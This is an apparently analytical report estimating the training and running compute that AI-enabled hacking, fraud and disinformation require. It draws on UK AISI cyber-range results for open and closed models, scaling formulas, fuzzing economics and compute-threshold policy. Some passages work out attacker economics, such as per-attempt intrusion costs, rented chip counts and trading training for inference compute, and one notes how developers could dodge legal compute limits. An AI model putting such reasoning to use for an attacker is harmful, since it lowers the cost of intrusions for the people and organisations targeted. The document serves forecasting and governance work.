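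GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open models did less well on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

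From these results, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow task results, because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't stay on track through a long task. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly better than their scores suggest.

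A model can match the frontier on one kind of hacking and be far behind on another. One example is Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether Kimi K3 could write exploits that gave an attacker full control of the target program. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that it succeeded in none of 41 attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

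Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the scores:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
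| Small company network with baseline security, attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, attacker starts outside without a password | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a well-secured network with no planted route in | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, either model could be noticeably better than the other. This matters little for an upper bound on the compute needed, because a single success is enough to establish one. The failures on Zero Energy are less conclusive, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time would still fail all twelve attempts about 7% of the time.

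The two completed ranges are more realistic than The Last Ones because they include working antivirus software, but they still have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also didn't test exploit writing this time. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's offensive abilities before release. The same training compute might therefore support a more dangerous model than the one AISI tested.

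Only closed models have solved Zero Energy, so open-weight models don't yet provide an upper bound on the training compute needed for this level of hacking. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on the index was GLM-5.3, which matched the score of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released later, about four and a half months after the Claude model it matched. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. These exploits targeted real software,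 although the model could use the fixes to locate the flaws.

Easy benchmarks can make the lag between closed and open models look shorter than it is. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests used in early comparisons, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits. Similarly, an open model that matches a closed one on an easy benchmark may still be less capable.

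### Working out the compute

The table applies the training formula to four open models, using their developers' figures for parameters and tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
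| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 49 billion | about 32 trillion | about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The chip-hours reported in DeepSeek's technical report for V3 are roughly consistent with the formula's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company used about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with similar computing speed. Dividing the estimate by that time gives about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or a third of the H100's rated speed, which real training runs often achieve.

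The bound for V4-Pro, one of the two models in AISI's July comparison, means that about 10^25 FLOP was enough to match Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks. If Z.ai built GLM-5.2 from GLM-5, as the name suggests, then 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP plus the compute for any later training was enough to match Opus 4.6 on those tasks and to get about a third of the way through The Last Ones. At half the H100's rated speed and $2 per chip-hour, 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $7.6 million.

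The two older base models give bounds on the compute needed for a lower level of hacking. CAISI tested models built on them using Cybench, a collection of exercises from hacking competitions, and CVE-Bench, which is based on known flaws in real software. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking each scored 40% on Cybench, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4, a closed model from May 2025, and 74% for GPT-5. On CVE-Bench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51%, compared with 67% for Opus 4 and 66% for GPT-5. A little over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting later training, was enough to come fairly close to Opus 4 on these tests, though not to GPT-5.

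Kimi K3.1 Pro would give the most useful bound, since it's the only one of these open models known to have completed a whole attack on a network with baseline defenses. But calculating its training compute requires the number of active parameters, and the 2.8 trillion that Maier (2026) gives for the base model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* is the total. If Moonshot trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens with every parameter active, training would have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With about 3% active, as in Kimi K2, it would have taken about 1.6 × 10^25. The lower figure is more plausible, because models this large are normally designed to use a small share of their parameters at a time. Both figures depend on a guess about the training data, so they are less reliable than those in the table.

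### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only the main training run, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking. For example, DeepSeek built both R1 and its revision, R1-0528, on the V3 base, so the formula gives both models 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In CAISI's tests, R1 scored 17% on Cybench and R1-0528 scored 36%.

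DeepSeek reported that the additional training for the original R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, only 5% of what V3 had taken, so the missing compute was small. Developers have since used much more. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot reported using substantially more reinforcement learning compute. If that later training took as much compute as the main run, the true upper bound would be double the calculated one.

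Distillation could leave much more compute uncounted. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, some of Kimi's ability came from the compute Anthropic used to train Fable. The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks, since the outputs may have covered mostly general knowledge and programming. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that open models trailed by about four months on its general index, a smaller gap than on its cyber index.

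The smaller training compute figure for a distilled model is the right one for forecasting when a capability will be widely available. It could be far too low for forecasting when the capability will first appear, because the first developer to reach a new level has no stronger model to distill.

These figures also leave out failed experiments. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3, for example, explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs. Somebody following a published recipe could skip most of those, so the known-methods minimum, which assumes the method is already known, doesn't count them. But a forecaster who wants to know which companies could develop a new hacking model should include them, because a developer working out a method for the first time can't skip them.

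The calculated figures leave out two other things, so the minimum may be well below them. One is that developers often train a small model on far more text than would give the best performance for a given amount of training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that recent open models used about 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known 2022 study recommended. A developer who cared only about training compute would choose a larger model and less text.

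How well a model hacks also depends on the software around it, which lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after an error. With better software or a larger token budget, a model trained with less compute might do as well.

### Small models and flaws that larger models found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. The security company AISLE then gave the relevant pieces of code to much smaller models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) reports that all eight models AISLE tried detected the flaw in Anthropic's most prominent example. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters.

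That model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI hasn't published how many tokens the model was trained on, but it disclosed that training the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. About 210,000 H100-hours at full rated speed would be 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the real figure is probably a third to a half of that. On this evidence, less than 10^24 FLOP of training compute is enough for a model to recognize at least one flaw that made headlines when a frontier model found it.

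Recognizing a flaw is much easier when someone has already picked out the right code. Mythos Preview had to search large programs in which nearly all the code was sound, while AISLE's models received a short extract that contained the flaw. A model that called every extract faulty would have detected the flaw every time. To find flaws in a whole program, a small model would need a low rate of false alarms, or people would have to check thousands of useless reports.

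AISLE, which sells AI security tools, argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. Its experiment supports a limited version of this claim. A small model may be good enough for one stage of the work if software can divide a program into suitable pieces and automatically check each suspected flaw. But no small model did the whole job, so the experiment doesn't give an upper bound on the training compute needed for it.

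### What closed developers have disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that many had taken considerably less and that Anthropic had clarified that the totals included reinforcement learning.

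Kaplan's statement usefully adds to the open-model evidence because it covers models near the frontier and leaves out less of their training. But he gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. The 2026 Claude models that are best at hacking could be the ones that took more than 10^26 FLOP, so his statement doesn't give an upper bound on the training compute behind any particular result on AISI's ranges.

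Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, wrote that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

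Even a threshold of 10^25 might not cover the open models that AISI tested in July. The main training runs of GLM-5 and V4-Pro both come out just below it, and whether the finished models exceed it depends on how much reinforcement learning their developers added. The threshold would still identify most of the largest runs, but it is probably already too high as an estimate of the compute needed for expert-level performance on narrow hacking tasks.

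Kaplan's post also supports Hooker's doubts about predicting hacking ability from scaling laws. Those laws predict a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, but models with the same loss can differ in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning can explain both cases because it improves a model's abilities without changing the loss from the main training run.

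The comparison between the two OpenAI models is weaker because Anthropic ran the tests with different settings. The three Sonnet models come from one company and had nearly equal loss, so they are better evidence that loss alone can't predict ability.

### The direct approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used loss to estimate how much compute would be enough for a model to do a job as well as people do. They reasoned that if even an ideal judge couldn't distinguish a model's written work from an expert's, the model could replace the expert in that work.

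The method starts with a scaling law. One widely used version, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla, is:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 represents the part of human text that no model could predict. The other two terms represent the model's avoidable error, which shrinks as the model gets larger and is trained on more tokens.

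The second step turns the avoidable error into a test of imitation. Imagine a judge who knows exactly how likely people are to write any given text, and how likely the model is to write it. Each token of the model's writing gives this judge a little evidence that a machine wrote it. The average amount of evidence per token, measured on a logarithmic scale, equals the avoidable error. To be 90% sure, starting from even odds, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, so:

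tokens needed ≈ ln 9 / avoidable error ≈ 2.2 / avoidable error

The scaling law gives an avoidable error of about 0.155 for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, split optimally between parameters and tokens. The ideal judge would identify that model after about 14 tokens. With 10^35 FLOP, the error falls to about 0.0045, and the judge would need nearly 500 tokens.

Real readers are much less perceptive than the ideal judge, so the third step multiplies the number of tokens by a slowdown factor. Nobody knows the right factor. If it is 20, a human reader would need about 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, to identify the 10^35 FLOP model. Barnett and Besiroglu use this method to estimate that matching human scientific writing would take about 10^35 FLOP, and forecasters have used that estimate to project when such a training run might become affordable.

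The figure is ten billion times the largest one in the table of open models. Barnett and Besiroglu present it as an upper bound, and there is good reason to think it is a very loose one. The method requires a model to eliminate every difference from human writing that a perfect judge would notice, even those that don't affect its work. A model with a recognizable style or odd word choices could still write a working exploit.

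Actual models show how loose it is. With the same slowdown factor, a human reader could tell a 10^25 FLOP model from a person after about 280 tokens (roughly 200 words). If a model could only do tasks as long as the text it can pass off as human, one trained with that much compute couldn't manage much more than a paragraph. But GLM-5.2, whose base model probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, completed about a third of a simulated attack that would take a human expert 20 hours.

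The calculation also extends the scaling law far beyond the evidence for it. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so 10^35 is more than eleven orders of magnitude higher. A small error in the exponents or the constant 1.69 would greatly change the answer. The formula describes 2022 training methods and leaves out reinforcement learning and later improvements in data and model design.

The direct approach's estimate of 10^35 FLOP might not be an upper bound for hacking. Hackers rarely write down everything they try during an intrusion, so a model could become very good at imitating published text without learning how they recover from mistakes. This objection is less serious than it was in 2023 because developers now train models by having them attempt hacking tasks. For the levels of hacking that open models have already reached, the measured bounds make the direct approach unnecessary.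 It could still be of some use for abilities that no model has, but 10^35 FLOP is so much compute that even if forecasters knew it would be enough, they could infer very little about when to expect those abilities.

### The limits in a draft treaty

Governments that wanted to prevent dangerous training runs would have to set a compute limit without knowing how little compute a dangerous model needs. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of more capable AI, proposed a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under supervision.

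The draft puts the ban far below the largest training runs of its time. Better methods let developers do more with the same compute, so a limit close to the frontier could soon permit models more capable than the ones it was meant to prevent. The supervised range lets inspectors check that a developer isn't disguising a larger project, while small experiments can continue without supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers are guesses, and their treaty would let a technical body revise them.

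All four models in the table of open models exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit, by between three and nine times, so the ban would have blocked them if it had been in force when developers trained them. The smaller gpt-oss model probably took less than 10^24 FLOP to train and would have been legal with supervision. The limit is therefore low enough to stop the open models that have done best in hacking tests so far, but it may not stop every model that could help an attacker.

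The treaty targets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, of which hacking is only one. A limit that works for one danger may be too high or too low for another. The lower number is also close to what very small groups can afford, so a government enforcing the supervised range would have to track clusters of about sixteen H100s.

Kaplan's disclosure renewed the argument over whether such limits can work. backslashN saw it as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon need too little compute for inspectors to notice. A commenter on the post replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Public evidence doesn't show how much training compute a model needs to break into a network like Zero Energy, because OpenAI hasn't published that figure for the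 two models that did so.

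## How much running compute an AI attack takes

The same trained model can achieve more in a cyberattack if the attacker lets it work for longer, lets it try again after a failure, or runs many copies at once. All of these use running compute.

### Longer attempts

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, gave models much larger budgets than testers usually allow. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. Software condensed the earlier part of each attempt so the model could keep track of it.

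Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones did.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The number of tokens doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. This rate can't continue indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%.

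Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's example, short attempts use 40 million tokens per success (2 million divided by 5%) and long ones use up to 167 million. These figures are averages over many tasks, so they don't show that short attempts are more efficient on any particular task. A 5% success rate could mean that the model always solves one easy task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case repeating short attempts on a hard task would be useless. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first fell as budgets grew, because very short attempts almost never worked. It then rose, as models used more tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong.

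*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 narrow hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, the paper counted any gain above one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement, so some of the gains may be small. Newer models solved more of the hard tasks, did so more consistently, and used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve. The running compute needed for a particular task therefore tends to fall as models improve, although the newest models can also make use of the largest budgets.

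Other kinds of work benefit less from a higher token limit. On one software engineering benchmark, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the score.

### Range results in April and May 2026

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the first two models to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI published results for both in April 2026 and again in May. By May it had a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, so the April and May results shouldn't be combined.

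| Published | Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

The April figures for Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's two completions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

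In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Both had the same token limit, so the difference came from the models.

With ten attempts each, two equally good checkpoints could differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, since no model had completed that range before. GPT-5.5's change from two completions to three could easily be chance.

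It is unclear whether more than 100 million tokens would have helped. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint was still making progress at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint leveled off before the limit, at a high average number of steps but short of all 32. This suggests that something other than a lack of tokens stopped its failed attempts. But the finding is based on only five attempts, and in May AISI still expected larger budgets to improve performance on its ranges.

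### The compute in one attempt

Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters, the same number as GLM-5, uses all 100 million tokens:

2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so this takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $11. AISI's actual costs were similar, averaging about $10 for attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens, and none of those attempts cost more than $60.

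Attacking 1,000 networks once each would take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which 33 H100s could do in a week for about $11,000. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* similarly assumes that running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much output, which is reasonable for attacks on separate targets. Against a single target, extra copies save less time, because many steps of an intrusion can't begin until earlier ones have finished.

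The actual compute can be much lower than the formula gives. McFadyen and colleagues count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. During an attack, a model is typically given the record of its earlier actions again at every turn, so the same text can be counted dozens of times. If the operator saves the intermediate results of reading that text, the chips don't have to repeat most of that computation.

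An attempt can take longer than its arithmetic alone would, because chips are inefficient at writing text for one user. To produce each token, a chip has to read all the active parameters from its memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so if each of the 40 billion parameters takes up one byte, the chip can write at most 84 tokens per second for a single attempt, using less than 1% of its computing speed. A million tokens would take more than three hours, compared with 80 seconds for the arithmetic at full speed.

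Companies that run models for many customers avoid most of this waste by processing many requests together, so reading the parameters once produces a token for each request. An attacker with hundreds of simultaneous targets could do the same, and would pay less per attempt than one with a single target. FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how well a chip runs models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

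### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, seven independent attempts have about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^7). At $11 per attempt, they would cost $77. A single longer attempt could need far more tokens to achieve a similar improvement, if success rises only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

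However, attempts are often not independent. Suppose that on half of all company networks, a model has a 60% chance of breaking in on each attempt, and that it has no chance on the rest because they lack a weakness it can exploit. Its average success rate on a first attempt is 30%, but after seven attempts on each network it will have broken into only about half. AISI's attempts all started from fresh copies of the same simulated network. A 30% success rate there is a reasonable basis for predicting the results of further attempts on that network, but it is little help in estimating how many other networks the model could break into.

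Earlier attempts can also lower a later attempt's odds of success by alerting the defenders, or raise them by making progress that the later attempt can use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the same system.

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks unrelated to hacking, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on medical questions and 19 on expert knowledge questions. On mathematics, software engineering and command-line tasks, where the model works step by step with tools, splitting added only 3 to 6 points, and only at budgets of several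 million tokens or more. Newer models generally gained less from splitting.

An intrusion is more like a command-line task than a medical question, so attackers would probably do best to give each attempt a lot of compute and use whatever is left for repeat attempts. However, nobody has published the same comparison for hacking.

### Trading training compute for running compute

If a weaker model can match a stronger one by working for longer, no single amount of training compute marks the point where an attack becomes possible. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how far running compute can replace training compute under several techniques, including searching through possible moves in a game and generating many answers and keeping the best.

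| Type of task | Increase in running compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson mention hacking as a possible example of a task whose solutions are easy to check. This fits finding flaws in software that attackers can run on their own machines, where they can test thousands of suspected exploits unnoticed. It applies much less well to a live intrusion, because failed attempts may alert the defenders.

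The estimate for tasks whose results are easy to check is also the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson saw such large savings only in coding problems and formal mathematics, and they got the figures by extending a formula over twice the range of the data it was based on. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the trade between training compute and running compute on newer models. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. The paper puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The increase in compute is probably even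 smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use fewer FLOP per token.

Attackers who have to train their own model could save money by using less training compute, even if each attempt then takes 25 times as much running compute. At 40% of an H100's rated speed and $2 per chip-hour, training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so using a tenth as much saves about $12.5 million. If each attempt then costs $275 instead of $11, the attacker spends less overall for up to about 47,000 attempts. If the exchange rate for science questions also held for hacking, a group with a few valuable targets would choose the smaller training run.

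Extra tokens may be a poor substitute for training on hard tasks such as long intrusions. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the larger of which took about nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget and generally gained more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks. On a test of scientific programming, it gained five times as much per token as the smaller model.

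For a given model, there may be attacks that no affordable amount of running compute can complete. McFadyen and colleagues found that on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress within the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

A curve therefore represents the minimum better than a single number does. Each point on the curve is a combination of training and running compute that is just enough for the attack. In the middle, an attacker can make up for less of one by using more of the other. Toward the ends, this stops working, so the curve is roughly L-shaped.

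*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that developers could use this trade to stay below a legal limit on training compute, by training a smaller model and running it for longer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that a rapid increase in the compute used to run models would make open-weight models somewhat less important, because people who download a model still have to pay to run it. At $11 per attempt, this cost is a small obstacle to hacking, but it would matter more for an attack that needed billions of tokens.

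### Memory as a separate minimum

A computer also needs enough memory to hold all of a model's parameters, including those inactive for a given token. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes. Compressing each one to half a byte cuts the memory needed by three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | H100s needed at half a byte |
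|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 42 GB | 11 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 GB | 59 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These figures assume 80 gigabytes of memory per H100 and exclude the memory the model needs for the text it is working on. The smallest model fits on a good laptop. In November, a software developer was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a somewhat larger open model, on his laptop (Willison 2026). But Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that completed AISI's ranges with baseline security, needs a small cluster even for a single attempt.

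Most home computers don't have enough memory, but a criminal group with a modest budget could rent 18 H100s for about $36 an hour. Unlike FLOP, the memory needed doesn't increase in proportion to the number of attacks, because many attempts can share one copy of the parameters and each adds only its own working space.

A patient attacker can use less memory by keeping the parameters on a disk and reading them as needed. If about 3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters are active, as assumed earlier, a chip has to read 42 gigabytes for each token it writes. A fast disk delivers about 7 gigabytes per second, so each token takes six seconds and a million tokens take more than two months. This might be acceptable for studying a program in private, but it would be far too slow for most intrusions.

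### The cost of finding new flaws

The designers of a simulated attack build weaknesses into the network so that the attack can succeed. In real software, an attacker may have to find a flaw that nobody has found before. Researchers have studied how the computing power needed to find new flaws grows in fuzzing, a testing method that automatically feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it crash.

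In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk analyzed more than four years' worth of processor time spent testing nearly 300 open-source programs. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws again. Finding new flaws takes much more computing power, because each additional flaw found in a fixed amount of time requires multiplying the number of machines, in some cases by two.

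Some flaws are much easier to trigger than others. If one input in a million triggers a flaw, a fuzzer will need about a million inputs to find it. If only one in a billion does, it will need about a thousand times as many. The fuzzer tends to find the flaws that are easiest to trigger first, so the ones that remain are increasingly hard to trigger.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which was already using more than 25,000 machines for fuzzing. Suppose Google ran 2.5 million machines for a month, and found and fixed five critical flaws. They estimate that an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more. They calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the timings of existing tests and assumed that the machines would coordinate perfectly, so a real attacker would need more machines than they estimate.

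Unlike fuzzers, AI models can read the code, work out where a mistake is likely and write an input designed to reach it. A flaw that extremely few altered inputs would trigger might be easy for a model to notice, which helps explain how Mythos Preview found serious flaws that had been in widely used software for decades. In this sense, AI avoids the exponential growth in compute that fuzzing requires.

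But AI search probably also needs increasing amounts of compute for each further gain. AISI found that success increases with the logarithm of the token budget, so equal gains require repeated doublings. Böhme and Falk's result has the same mathematical form. The comparison is imperfect, because AISI measured success on tasks with known solutions and not the discovery of new flaws. Still, it suggests that an attacker who only adds running compute to an existing model will get less and less from each addition.

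AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each improvement in AI makes some previously undiscoverable flaws findable and reveals that others are still too hard to find. AISLE benefits commercially if the search never ends, but its argument is consistent with McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models solve tasks that older ones couldn't solve even with large budgets.

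If defenders search for flaws first with the same model and fix what they find, an attacker may need many times the defenders' compute to find a flaw they missed. An attacker with a better model might need very little compute. An attacker can also skip the search by using a published flaw that the target hasn't fixed.

### Fraud and disinformation campaigns

Some harmful uses of AI need far less running compute than an intrusion. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, email fraud, voice-cloning fraud and extortion with fake images. Puri based the scale of each campaign on real cases. One was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. Another was a fraud that cost the technology company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015.

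He divided each campaign into text, images and audio, and measured the work needed to generate them on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017. He then varied the size of the model, the length of the messages and the number of items, and multiplied the highest estimates by ten to allow for work he had left out. Even at those higher estimates, ten V100s were enough for every campaign. He estimated that ten used ones would cost thousands of dollars.

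The formula for running compute shows why the disinformation campaign needs so little. At the top of his range, a model with 30 billion parameters would write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. Not counting the compute for reading instructions, this takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute in one 100-million-token intrusion attempt.

Puri estimated what it would take to produce the material, but didn't test whether it would deceive anyone. He assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would be good enough, though he acknowledged that this hadn't been fully proven for these campaigns. For the email fraud, he also assumed that the attacker already had access to the company's email accounts, which is often the difficult part. The simulation therefore shows that a lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent this kind of fraud, but it doesn't establish the minimum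 computing power needed to break into a network.

A limit on running compute wouldn't be a practical way to stop such campaigns, because it would also block ordinary biological research. Puri estimated that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP. That is about as much as the largest version of the disinformation campaign.

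## Whether weapons design needs a minimum of compute

The US government has tried to slow other countries' weapons programs by limiting their access to computers. During the Cold War it required licenses to export fast computers, partly because officials believed that designing nuclear weapons took enormous computing power. Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, joined these controls in 1984. The two governments eventually expressed the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which is roughly comparable to FLOP/s. By 1994 the limit was 1,500 MTOPS, or about 1.5 × 10^9 operations per second.

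### Finding a limit worth enforcing

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study funded by the Department of Commerce, examined whether export controls on high-performance computers still made sense. It identified three premises behind the controls: some important military problems require such computers, unfriendly countries have everything else they need to work on those problems, and governments can keep the computers from them. If either of the first two premises is false, there is no reason for controls, and if the third is false, the controls don't work.

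To test these premises, Goodman and colleagues looked for two numbers. One was the lowest limit that officials could enforce. Companies sold small, easily upgraded computers by the thousand through many dealers, so nobody could track them all. They estimated that in mid-1995 this made any computer below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable.

The other number was the highest limit worth setting, because a limit above what an important military application needed would let other countries buy computers powerful enough to run it. The first group of research applications that needed more than the uncontrollable level started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting, started at about 10,000 MTOPS.

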